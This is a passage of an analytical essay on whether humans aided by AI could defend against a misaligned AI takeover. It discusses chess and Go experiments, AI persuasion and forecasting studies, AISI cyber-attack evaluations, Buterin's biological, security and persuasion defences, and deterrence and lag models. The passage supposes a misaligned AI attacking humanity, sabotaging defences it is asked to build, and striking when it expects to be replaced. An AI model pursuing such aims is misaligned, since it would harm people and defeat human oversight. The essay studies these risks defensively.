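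By 2017 this advantage was gone or nearly gone. A program playing without human help won that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best team of human and computer came third. That is only one tournament, but correspondence chess supports the same conclusion. Its players have days for each move and may use engines, so every contestant is a person with an AI. Leonardo Ljubicic, who had just won the 28th world championship, told an interviewer that success depended on giving the computer more good ideas than your opponent does. But the Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 per cent of the games in that final ended in draws.

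The 32nd final, which finished in October 2022, had about the same proportion of draws, with 119 in 136 games. But one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a forum user's count. The Spectator reports that he seems to have forfeited nearly all of those 13, often in satisfactory positions. Excluding his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97 per cent.

The winner, Jon Edwards, won two games and drew fourteen. One win was against the player who forfeited, and the other came from an opponent's clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how quickly his own contribution had shrunk. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move he had prepared in advance, which people and machines had missed because it seems to lose a piece. After neural-network engines arrived, he could no longer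 win by doing more research than his opponents.

In the 32nd final he tried a slow plan in a blocked position, which he thought engines still played badly. He wanted to force one of his opponent's pawns to advance three times so that he could then bring his rooks round to attack. The first advance took 37 moves. He then worked out that the second would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for the opponent to claim a draw. He tried another route, but the game was still drawn.

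The draws show how hard it is to beat someone who has an equally good engine. That is encouraging for defenders, since humanity would be content with a draw, but only if their AI is about as good as the attacker's. The draws don't prove that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a player might improve on the engine's moves and still never win.

### Go and the search for weaknesses

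In Go, people have also improved by studying AI. Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that professional players made better moves after seeing superhuman play from DeepMind's AlphaGo. Unlike the help an engine gives during a game, this improvement remains when players compete without AI, but it didn't make them as strong as the programs.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained AI opponents solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and then consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. Training KataGo to defend against the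 attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

Human contributions were much more valuable here than in recent chess. The researchers built a tool to find a situation that KataGo handled badly, rather than trying to play better Go than it did. KataGo lost despite being far more capable, contrary to premise 4 of the takeover argument.

But the researchers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked, and KataGo could not detect that it was being studied. An AI company that holds a copy of a dangerous model could practise against it in the same way, though a model that detected this might behave differently. An attacker could also look for such weaknesses in the AI that people rely on.

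### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest, or at forecasting geopolitical events. Researchers have since tested claims close to both predictions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 members of the public, who took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how much each type of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

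| Persuader | Number | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | several models | about 13 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues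 also estimated how persuasive each of the 275 people in the first two experiments was, and no one's estimate exceeded the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed that machines far outperform people at tasks where speed counts, which they thought were rare, but changing someone's mind by text message seems to be one.

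The experiments don't test a person working with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text. A canvasser who could paste the AI's replies would presumably be about as persuasive as the AI, but might add little to them.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who spoke to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who spoke to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

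The donors acted against their own interest in the narrow sense that they ended up with less money. But they knew what they were giving up, and as in the earlier tests with a £20 bonus, many people support the cause anyway. The experiment shows that AI is better than professionals at getting people to accept a small cost, which is some evidence against the prediction. It doesn't show that AI can get people to do things they would refuse to do if they understood them.

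Another finding is closer to that case. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who can't detect false claims may act against their own interest while believing they are serving it.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 to divide, their earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave. This might not matter if an AI needed only a single favour, but an AI that needed lasting allies would have to keep talking to them. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and friends or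 colleagues might be harder for an AI to outdo.

### Forecasting

Professional forecasters were still ahead of AI in February 2026. That month, Metaculus (2026), a platform where people and programs predict real events, projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

AI forecasting has improved at least that fast. On 5 September, an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, had announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters.

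*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written shortly before the September result, is more cautious about what such results prove. "Level" means the scores were statistically indistinguishable, and the writer compares success in tournaments to winning exhibition games. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has no obvious motive to play down their achievements.

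He also notes that the top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so the two humans in the top five may have had AI help. If they did, the AIs were competing with assisted humans. Narayanan and Kapoor asked for that comparison, since their prediction applied particularly to teams with simple automated tools. Any advantage such teams still have over AI alone is no longer obvious.

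As in persuasion, much of the AI's strength comes from how much it can do in a short time. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and watched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. The writer says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

AI still seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory at the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional questions matter in a conflict because choosing between plans requires predicting what would happen under each.

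So far, AI has matched the best forecasters on ordinary questions more clearly than it has surpassed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could say this is what they would expect. If skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will catch up with them and then stop improving. If the limit is much higher, as the AI Futures Project believes, AI should clearly surpass them, perhaps within a year or two at the present rate.

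Some traders' results suggest that forecasting above the human level is possible. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market whose prices reflect the forecasts of many people betting their own money. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and among so many traders, a few would do extremely well by luck.

People still contribute to the best AI forecasts by building the systems that make them. Small companies take language models from several developers, give them data that others lack, and have them debate a question before answering. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind these specialised systems. Like the amateurs who won the freestyle chess tournament in 2005, the people who build these systems are good at organising their machines but don't know more than the experts.

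### How much the person would have to add

The lag model assumed that defenders are exactly as capable as the AI they use. To include what people add, suppose that working with them multiplies the AI's capability by *c*. The attacker's lead becomes

ratio = 2^(L/D) / c

where *L* is the lag and *D* the doubling time. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of four, the ratio is 2.8 divided by *c*. Where people add nothing, *c* is 1, and the human side is as strong as the AI that serves it. To cancel the lag completely, they would have to make their AI 2.8 times as capable. If they get in its way, as the people judging hotel reviews did, *c* is below 1 and the gap widens. A value of 0.8 would raise the ratio to 3.5.

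Nobody has measured *c* for anything like a conflict with an AI, and a Hedges' *g* from a laboratory can't be converted into a value for *c*. But if good organisation is worth about six months in forecasting, it could make up for a lag of that length in forecasting, provided the attacker wasn't equally well organised. An AI could build the same sort of system for itself and might need less help than people do.

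## Defences in biology, computer security and persuasion

How well people direct their AI during an attack matters less if they have already made the attack hard to carry out. Vitalik Buterin argues that people could prepare for engineered disease, hacking and persuasion, the three methods that the AI in *AI 2027* relies on most. He calls his arguments speculative but thinks the same of the scenario. He also thinks his arguments become stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that more time would leave more room for defences. Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong, where he and other readers answered it point by point.

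### Biology

Against airborne disease, Buterin combines three measures:

- cleaner air, through ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light, so that fewer germs get from one person to another;
- early detection, through automatic tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can stay away from others;
- stronger immunity, starting with a simple boost to the body's defences in the airways.

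He suggests that these might cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5. If they work independently, the factors multiply:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with a disease about as contagious as measles infects 15 others on average when nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut in transmission lowers that to 15 / 18, or about 0.8, so each round of infections is smaller than the last and the disease dies out. After a tenfold cut the figure is still 15 / 10 = 1.5, and the disease keeps spreading. Buterin puts the combined effect at perhaps 10- to 20-fold and says that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, but that is true only towards the top of his range.

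The measures also have to reach nearly everyone. If they cover a share *c* of transmission, then

people infected by each case = 15 × (1 − *c* + *c*/18)

With 80 per cent covered, each case still infects about 3.7 others. Stronger measures would hardly help, since each case would infect 3 others even if that 80 per cent were perfectly protected. The measures would have to cover nearly 99 per cent of transmission to bring the number of new infections per case below 1. Covering 80 per cent is just enough for a disease that each person passes on to only 4 others.

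A defence that fails to stop an outbreak can still slow it, which gives people more time to respond. One case leads to about 760,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection if each person infects 15 others, but to fewer than 700 if each infects 3.7. Health authorities could trace and isolate a few hundred people if they knew about the outbreak.

The multiplication is also optimistic because someone who gets an early warning and stays at home mostly endangers the people they live with, whom cleaner air in offices and trains does not protect from that exposure. Cutting transmission also doesn't help the people whom an attacker infects directly. Buterin accepts that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did beforehand.

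Buterin described all three measures in 2025 as technologies under development, though they are at different stages. Filters and ultraviolet lamps are ordinary products, and the difficulty is fitting them in enough buildings. Detection is further off. The PCR tests used in the Covid pandemic copy genetic sequences that their designers already know, so they can't find an unknown virus. Buterin's plan needs more complex methods that continuously check the environment in many places for new sequences. For immunity, he wants something more effective, safer, more general and easier to make locally than the Covid vaccines, which took about eleven months from published genome to first approvals.

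In the LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky doubts that people will build such defences in time. He points out that even after Covid, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in fast defences against the next pandemic. Another reader guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of people would equip themselves. But much of the work doesn't depend on individual choice, since a landlord who fits filters protects every tenant.

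Better AI may also help attackers more than defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and adds that AI may increase it. One reason, given in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, defenders could lose even with the best AI. Air filters avoid this problem because they catch airborne germs even if no one has identified them.

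### Computer security

Buterin expects defenders to win in the end, but many people, including professionals, think that nobody can make a computer system truly secure, and that defenders can only repair flaws quickly and deter attackers by keeping a stock of undisclosed flaws to use against them. His reason is that a developer can search a program for flaws before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait for the release. If both have the same excellent AI for finding flaws, the developer runs it on each new version and repairs what it finds, leaving attackers no flaws to exploit. Developers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does little damage elsewhere.

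Buterin accepts that if only the attacker had such an AI, the attacker would find many flaws at first. His evidence for the long-run trend is thin. It is a chart of falling error rates in carefully written software, which he based on a survey by an AI research tool. He has a better argument against the scenario itself. *AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they couldn't write code without serious flaws, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario describes. This is a good reason to think secure software would be possible in that world, but it doesn't show that the copies would write it for us.

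He expects some flaws to survive, because developers will tolerate errors where security doesn't matter, and because no tool can be sure what people meant a program to do. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. The second may apply, since somebody still has to decide who gets access to what. The break-in at Hugging Face began with credentials that an agent found exposed on the internet, and a program without flaws would have accepted them too.

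The offence-defence balance is how much effort or how many resources a defender needs to stop an attack, relative to what the attacker puts in. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this balance can shift as both sides invest more, first towards the attacker and then towards the defender, although many writers treat it as a fixed property of a technology. They compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because attackers can go round it, so doubling the spending to complete it makes it far more than twice as hard to overcome.

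To apply this to software, suppose that a system has *N* unknown flaws, of which the attackers find *A* and the defenders *D*, each at random. Attackers can use a flaw only if the defenders have missed it, so on average

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

where neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. The table works this out for 100 flaws. In the last column the attackers find 2.8 times as many flaws as the defenders until there are none left to find. In the earlier lag model, 2.8 was the attacker's lead over defenders whose AI was six months behind.

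| Flaws the defenders find | Usable flaws, both sides equally good | Usable flaws, attackers 2.8 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 25 |
| 36 | 23 | 64 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides have found few flaws, more searching helps the attackers, because each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed. Later, the defenders have found so many that few remain. The attackers' lead matters a lot when the defenders have found 36 flaws, but hardly at all when they have found 90. So if defenders can find nearly every flaw, slightly older AI may be good enough for defence. In the ratio form of the contest function, by contrast, a lead of 2.8 has the same effect however capable both sides become.

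The model assumes that no new flaws appear. In practice AI writes a lot of new code, which has its own flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence wins decisively only if defenders find most flaws faster than developers introduce them. The model also assumes that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so it may not be enough for defenders to find 90 out of 100.

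The shift towards defence happens only where defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they can do this against missiles. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90 per cent of the interceptors hit, one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and a hundred get through in an attack of a thousand. The ship can't put up a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

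Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens, and attacks that trick people into giving attackers access, to future work. Their reasoning still suggests that the choice of biological defences matters. Nobody could prepare a separate vaccine for every pathogen someone might design, but filters in every building would cover all the airborne ones at once.

So it may not be useful to ask whether attack or defence has the advantage overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the goal should be to push the balance further towards defence, whatever it is now. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the eventual advantage to defenders depends on their spending the money, and focuses on the organisations that lag behind.

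### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AISI tests how well AI can attack whole company networks, as well as how it does on separate hacking tasks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results on The Last Ones, a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

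Neither network had active defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It had automated protection on its computers, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

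On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

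Zero Energy still had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded during the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off some of the Windows protections, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. But the results may understate what the models can do. AISI thinks that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could each improve them, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

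In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations protect their computers, says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

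Other tests give some idea of how much a security team might add. The security company Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra separately, found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51. If this pattern holds, models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, which would benefit defenders who watch their networks closely.

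Defenders would need good monitoring tools. When AISI had several models search its own systems for flaws, every model found something worth repairing, but one basic commercial alarm system flagged none of their activity. The exercise is a small example of what Buterin recommends, since AISI found the flaws before an attacker did. A fairer test of his claim than Zero Energy would let the defenders run the same model on their network first and repair whatever it found.

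Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. In Buterin's ideal case, developers find and repair flaws before release, but an enormous amount of older software is already in use. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems they can't repair or monitor. Speed probably matters because, judging by the Zero Energy runs, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could make about ten median-length attacks in a row in a week, and an attacker could run many copies. Haigh says none of his advice is new, so many organisations have presumably had it for years without following it.

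### Persuasion

Good filters and secure software would be little use if an AI could persuade people to switch them off or never install them. Buterin proposes to give each person an AI adviser that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. The adviser would see the same messages as its user and warn of scams, false claims or attempts at pressure. It would not have to be as capable as the persuading AI. Buterin wants a person to face a superintelligent persuader with help from a slightly less superintelligent analyst, rather than alone.

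AI was so persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues because it could make many claims faster than a person could. In principle, an adviser could counter this by checking claims at the same speed. But a one-sided selection of true claims can mislead just as well as false ones, so the adviser would also have to notice what the persuader had left out.

Existing advisers do something much simpler. Buterin mentions "scattered pilots", such as Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He also suggests scam protection as a natural market for trying such advisers. A suspicious link or payment address is fairly easy to check against a list, but it is harder to tell whether a long, friendly conversation is leading someone towards a bad decision. Researchers could test whether an adviser helps with that by repeating the persuasion experiments and giving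 an adviser to some of the participants.

Yudkowsky asks why, if defensive AI naturally keeps pace, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs encouraged. One likely reason is that this kind of help works only if people want it. A customer who fears fraud will pay for a scam detector, but someone who completely trusts a chatbot doesn't want a second AI to contradict it.

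Buterin concedes that giving everyone an adviser within the *AI 2027* timeline would be very hard. He thinks it may be enough to provide advisers to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. This would protect laws and budgets better than it would protect the public, but in several takeover stories the AI gets much of its help from ordinary people.

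Buterin would also like the information system to be less uniform, and thinks this is slowly happening as people spread out from a few large platforms. An AI that controlled a dominant platform could mislead nearly everyone at once, whereas with many independent sources it would have to win over each of them. The benefit is smaller if all the sources use the same AI model to write and check their articles. Fragmentation also weakens his other defences, because a warning about a new disease is useful only if most people believe it.

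### Making an attack too risky

In each of these cases, the defenders might make an attack less likely to succeed without making success impossible. Buterin argues that this could be enough to deter the AI if it already has a powerful position to lose.

To put this in numbers, count complete control of the world as 1, the AI's present position as *v*, and what it would have left after a failed attack as *f*. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking is worthwhile when

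*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f* > *v*

which is the same as *p* > (*v* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose the AI values its present position at 0.6, a successful attack at 1 and a failed one at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, so defences that cut that chance from 95 to 50 per cent would prevent the attack, even though half of such attacks would succeed. If the AI expected people to replace it soon, it might value its present position at only 0.1, and it would then attack if its chance of success were above 10 per cent.

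The threshold falls from 60 to 20 per cent if a failed first strike would still leave the AI with 0.5, perhaps because it would probably win the war that followed. Kokotajlo raises this problem. He suspects that real events would be messier than the sudden victory in *AI 2027*, and he agrees that good defences could rule out such a victory. But he argues that by then the AI would have huge robot armies built in the United States and China. France would have to defeat those armies to stay independent, even if nobody could hack its power grid.

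Even an AI that finds the risk too high today might simply wait for better odds, so the defences would have to keep improving. Buterin says that his countermeasures, if they are to protect more than a few enthusiasts, rest on three preconditions:

- local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all;
- the leading AI can't hack the defences of every country or city at once;
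- the leading AI does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to make the effort to defend themselves.

He thinks control could end up either local or centralised. Police forces are centralised in some countries and local in others, and governments may rely on a single contractor or choose a mixture of local and open-source systems. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, doubts that police forces could hold out against a national army run by AI. He suggests that armies could instead use different companies' AIs in different units, although those AIs might all be misaligned and cooperate with one another.

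Relying on one company's AI to run the police, maintain the software and answer everyone's questions about the news could undermine all three preconditions, because an AI that subverted the company would defeat all of Buterin's defences together. The risk of subversion is one reason he prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". A worldwide surveillance system built to catch attackers would be a powerful weapon for any AI that took it over, but an air filter could not be used that way.

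Kokotajlo thinks protection of this kind isn't always possible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case and would rather make sure that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

### Methods nobody has listed

The alignment researcher Abram Demski, replying to Kokotajlo's post, objects to Buterin's approach of taking each method the AI uses in *AI 2027* and showing that it might fail. He argues that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people have thought of, so showing that the listed ones could fail doesn't show that people would be safe. This is the same reasoning as in the chess engine argument, that we can expect to lose without knowing the moves.

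Zero Energy gives this objection some support. Specialists designed the network, a government agency helped review its security, and none of them knew a way in. The models found one in every completed run, developing new techniques and using a router fault that AISI hadn't noticed. Buterin points out that his biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. He argues that neither would give the AI a sudden, complete victory, and that it is easier to see how defenders could match them.

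Yet defenders don't always have to foresee the method. An air filter, unlike a vaccine, works against airborne germs that its makers never had in mind. An offline copy of important records survives any attack that comes through the network. A security team that notices strange behaviour can disconnect a machine before it understands what is happening, but Zero Energy had no such team. Any method has to reach people or the things they depend on, and defenders can protect those without listing every way of attacking them. Such protection has limits too, since an air filter doesn't stop a drone.

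New methods are also risky for the AI, because they are untried and it can't rehearse an attack on a whole civilisation without giving itself away. A superintelligence could test parts of its plan in secret and simulate others, but some uncertainty would remain. If Buterin's defences blocked the well-understood methods, the AI would have to rely on less certain ones, which would lower its chance of success. It might still attack, but deterrence only requires lowering that chance.

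The objection shows that no list of defences can guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that defences make little difference. How much difference they make depends on how many good methods of attack remain, which in turn depends on how much more capable the AI is than the people and machines trying to find those methods first. Kokotajlo grants that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare for any particular strategy quickly enough. But he expects the defenders to lose if their AI is too far behind, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. Demski thinks sabotage might be unnecessary, because in *AI 2027* the attacking AIs also develop the defences and could leave out the crucial ones.

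## Whether defenders would have AI they can trust in time

Demski's warning assumes that people get their defences from the same AIs that mean to attack them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considered a more hopeful case, in which people have AI that is about as capable as the attacker and does what they want. The assumption is that, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. For example, if the misaligned AI gets rich by founding companies, the people's AI can found companies too and pay the people the profits.

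Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could form 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and each copying its methods. By symmetry, every group can expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would keep 99 per cent of the influence. The researcher Jessica Taylor made this argument, and Christiano later set out the assumption it needs.

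The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both would win, which is impossible. The proof works even if nobody knows what the winning strategy would be. But people in a conflict with an AI would have to carry out the strategy they copied, so they would need to understand it or have an AI that did.

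Christiano thought the assumption was a plausible starting point, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. He thought the most important was that people might not manage to build AI that does what they want, in which case building a cleverer AI would be a good strategy for the AI but not for them. He also noted that an AI can threaten to release a plague that would not harm it, and may accept a risk of destroying the world that people would refuse. Misaligned AIs might also find it easier than people do to work together. People will also spend some of their resources on things they care about besides long-run influence. In the comments, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

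The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes. Christiano answered that users could leave the strategy to the AI and tell it only to make them money and keep them in control of the company that earned it. Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow instructions when he argued that such an AI was safe, but broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano replied that his narrow examples described a step in training, not the finished AI.

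Dai also suggested treating the assumption as a goal to work towards. To reach it, people would need trustworthy AI that was not far behind the attacker and arrived early enough for them to prepare. They would also have to stop misaligned AIs from joining forces against them. Kokotajlo and others argued about all of this in July 2025 while discussing Buterin's essay.

### Six months behind

Kokotajlo thinks that a six-month lag would probably be too long for the defenders during an intelligence explosion. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and the work of making it trustworthy would slow that company down. He expects this "alignment tax" to cost more than three months. The delays add up:

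lag of trusted AI = lag of the company + delay from making its AI trustworthy

A company that was three months behind and spent four more months on safety would be seven months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the lag model gives the attacker a capability ratio of 3.4 instead of 1.7.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that six months seemed fine, because a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. He and Kokotajlo may be thinking of different doubling times. If AI software doubled in capability every month, a side six months behind would face software 64 times as capable as its own. Factories and robots probably can't grow that fast. If they doubled in number once a year, a side that started six months late would always have about 70 per cent as many as its rival. Davidson is right to be relaxed about a conflict in which both sides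 must first build factories and robots, but Kokotajlo's fear fits one that a side can win quickly with a better plan, for instance by taking control of robots and computers that other people have already built.

Kokotajlo also doubts that the lag would stay constant. He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies in *AI 2027* merge with their competitors or drive them out of business with better products. Once the last independent rival stops developing AI, that rival's lag grows by a month every month. The lag model then gives the same result as it would if the defenders' capability had stopped growing.

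### Measured lags

The best available measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Defenders who distrusted every leading company could still run an open-weight model on their own machines, where nobody could cut off their access to it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 the institute found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

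The lag in hacking has been longer. AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that it was six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months for recent models. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, came out in June 2026. It did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, but on a simulated company network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model and reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but that its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

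AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. By October, open-weight models had not caught up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

The table converts these lags into capability ratios with the lag model.

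| What the tests measured | Lag in months | Ratio, doubling every four months | Ratio, doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| General ability, May 2026 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 | 2.8–5.7 | 8–32 |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 | 2–3.4 | 4–11 |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | 2.8–3.4 | 8–11 |

The four-month figure for general ability may understate how far behind open-weight models are. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its index and says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The two figures can differ because the lag in months counts back to the first closed model that was as good, while the gap in points is measured against the best closed model now. A burst of strong closed models can widen the gap in points without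 changing the lag in months.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ability from open-weight ones. In most takeover stories, the attacker is itself the most advanced closed model, so the defenders are the ones who lag. If its developer has not released it, they are further behind than these figures show. But they might be able to use a rival company's closed model, which would narrow the gap.

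Older models are also cheaper, so defenders could run more of them. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28. Defenders with a fixed budget could therefore search far more code with DeepSeek's model, though this wouldn't help with flaws it couldn't find.

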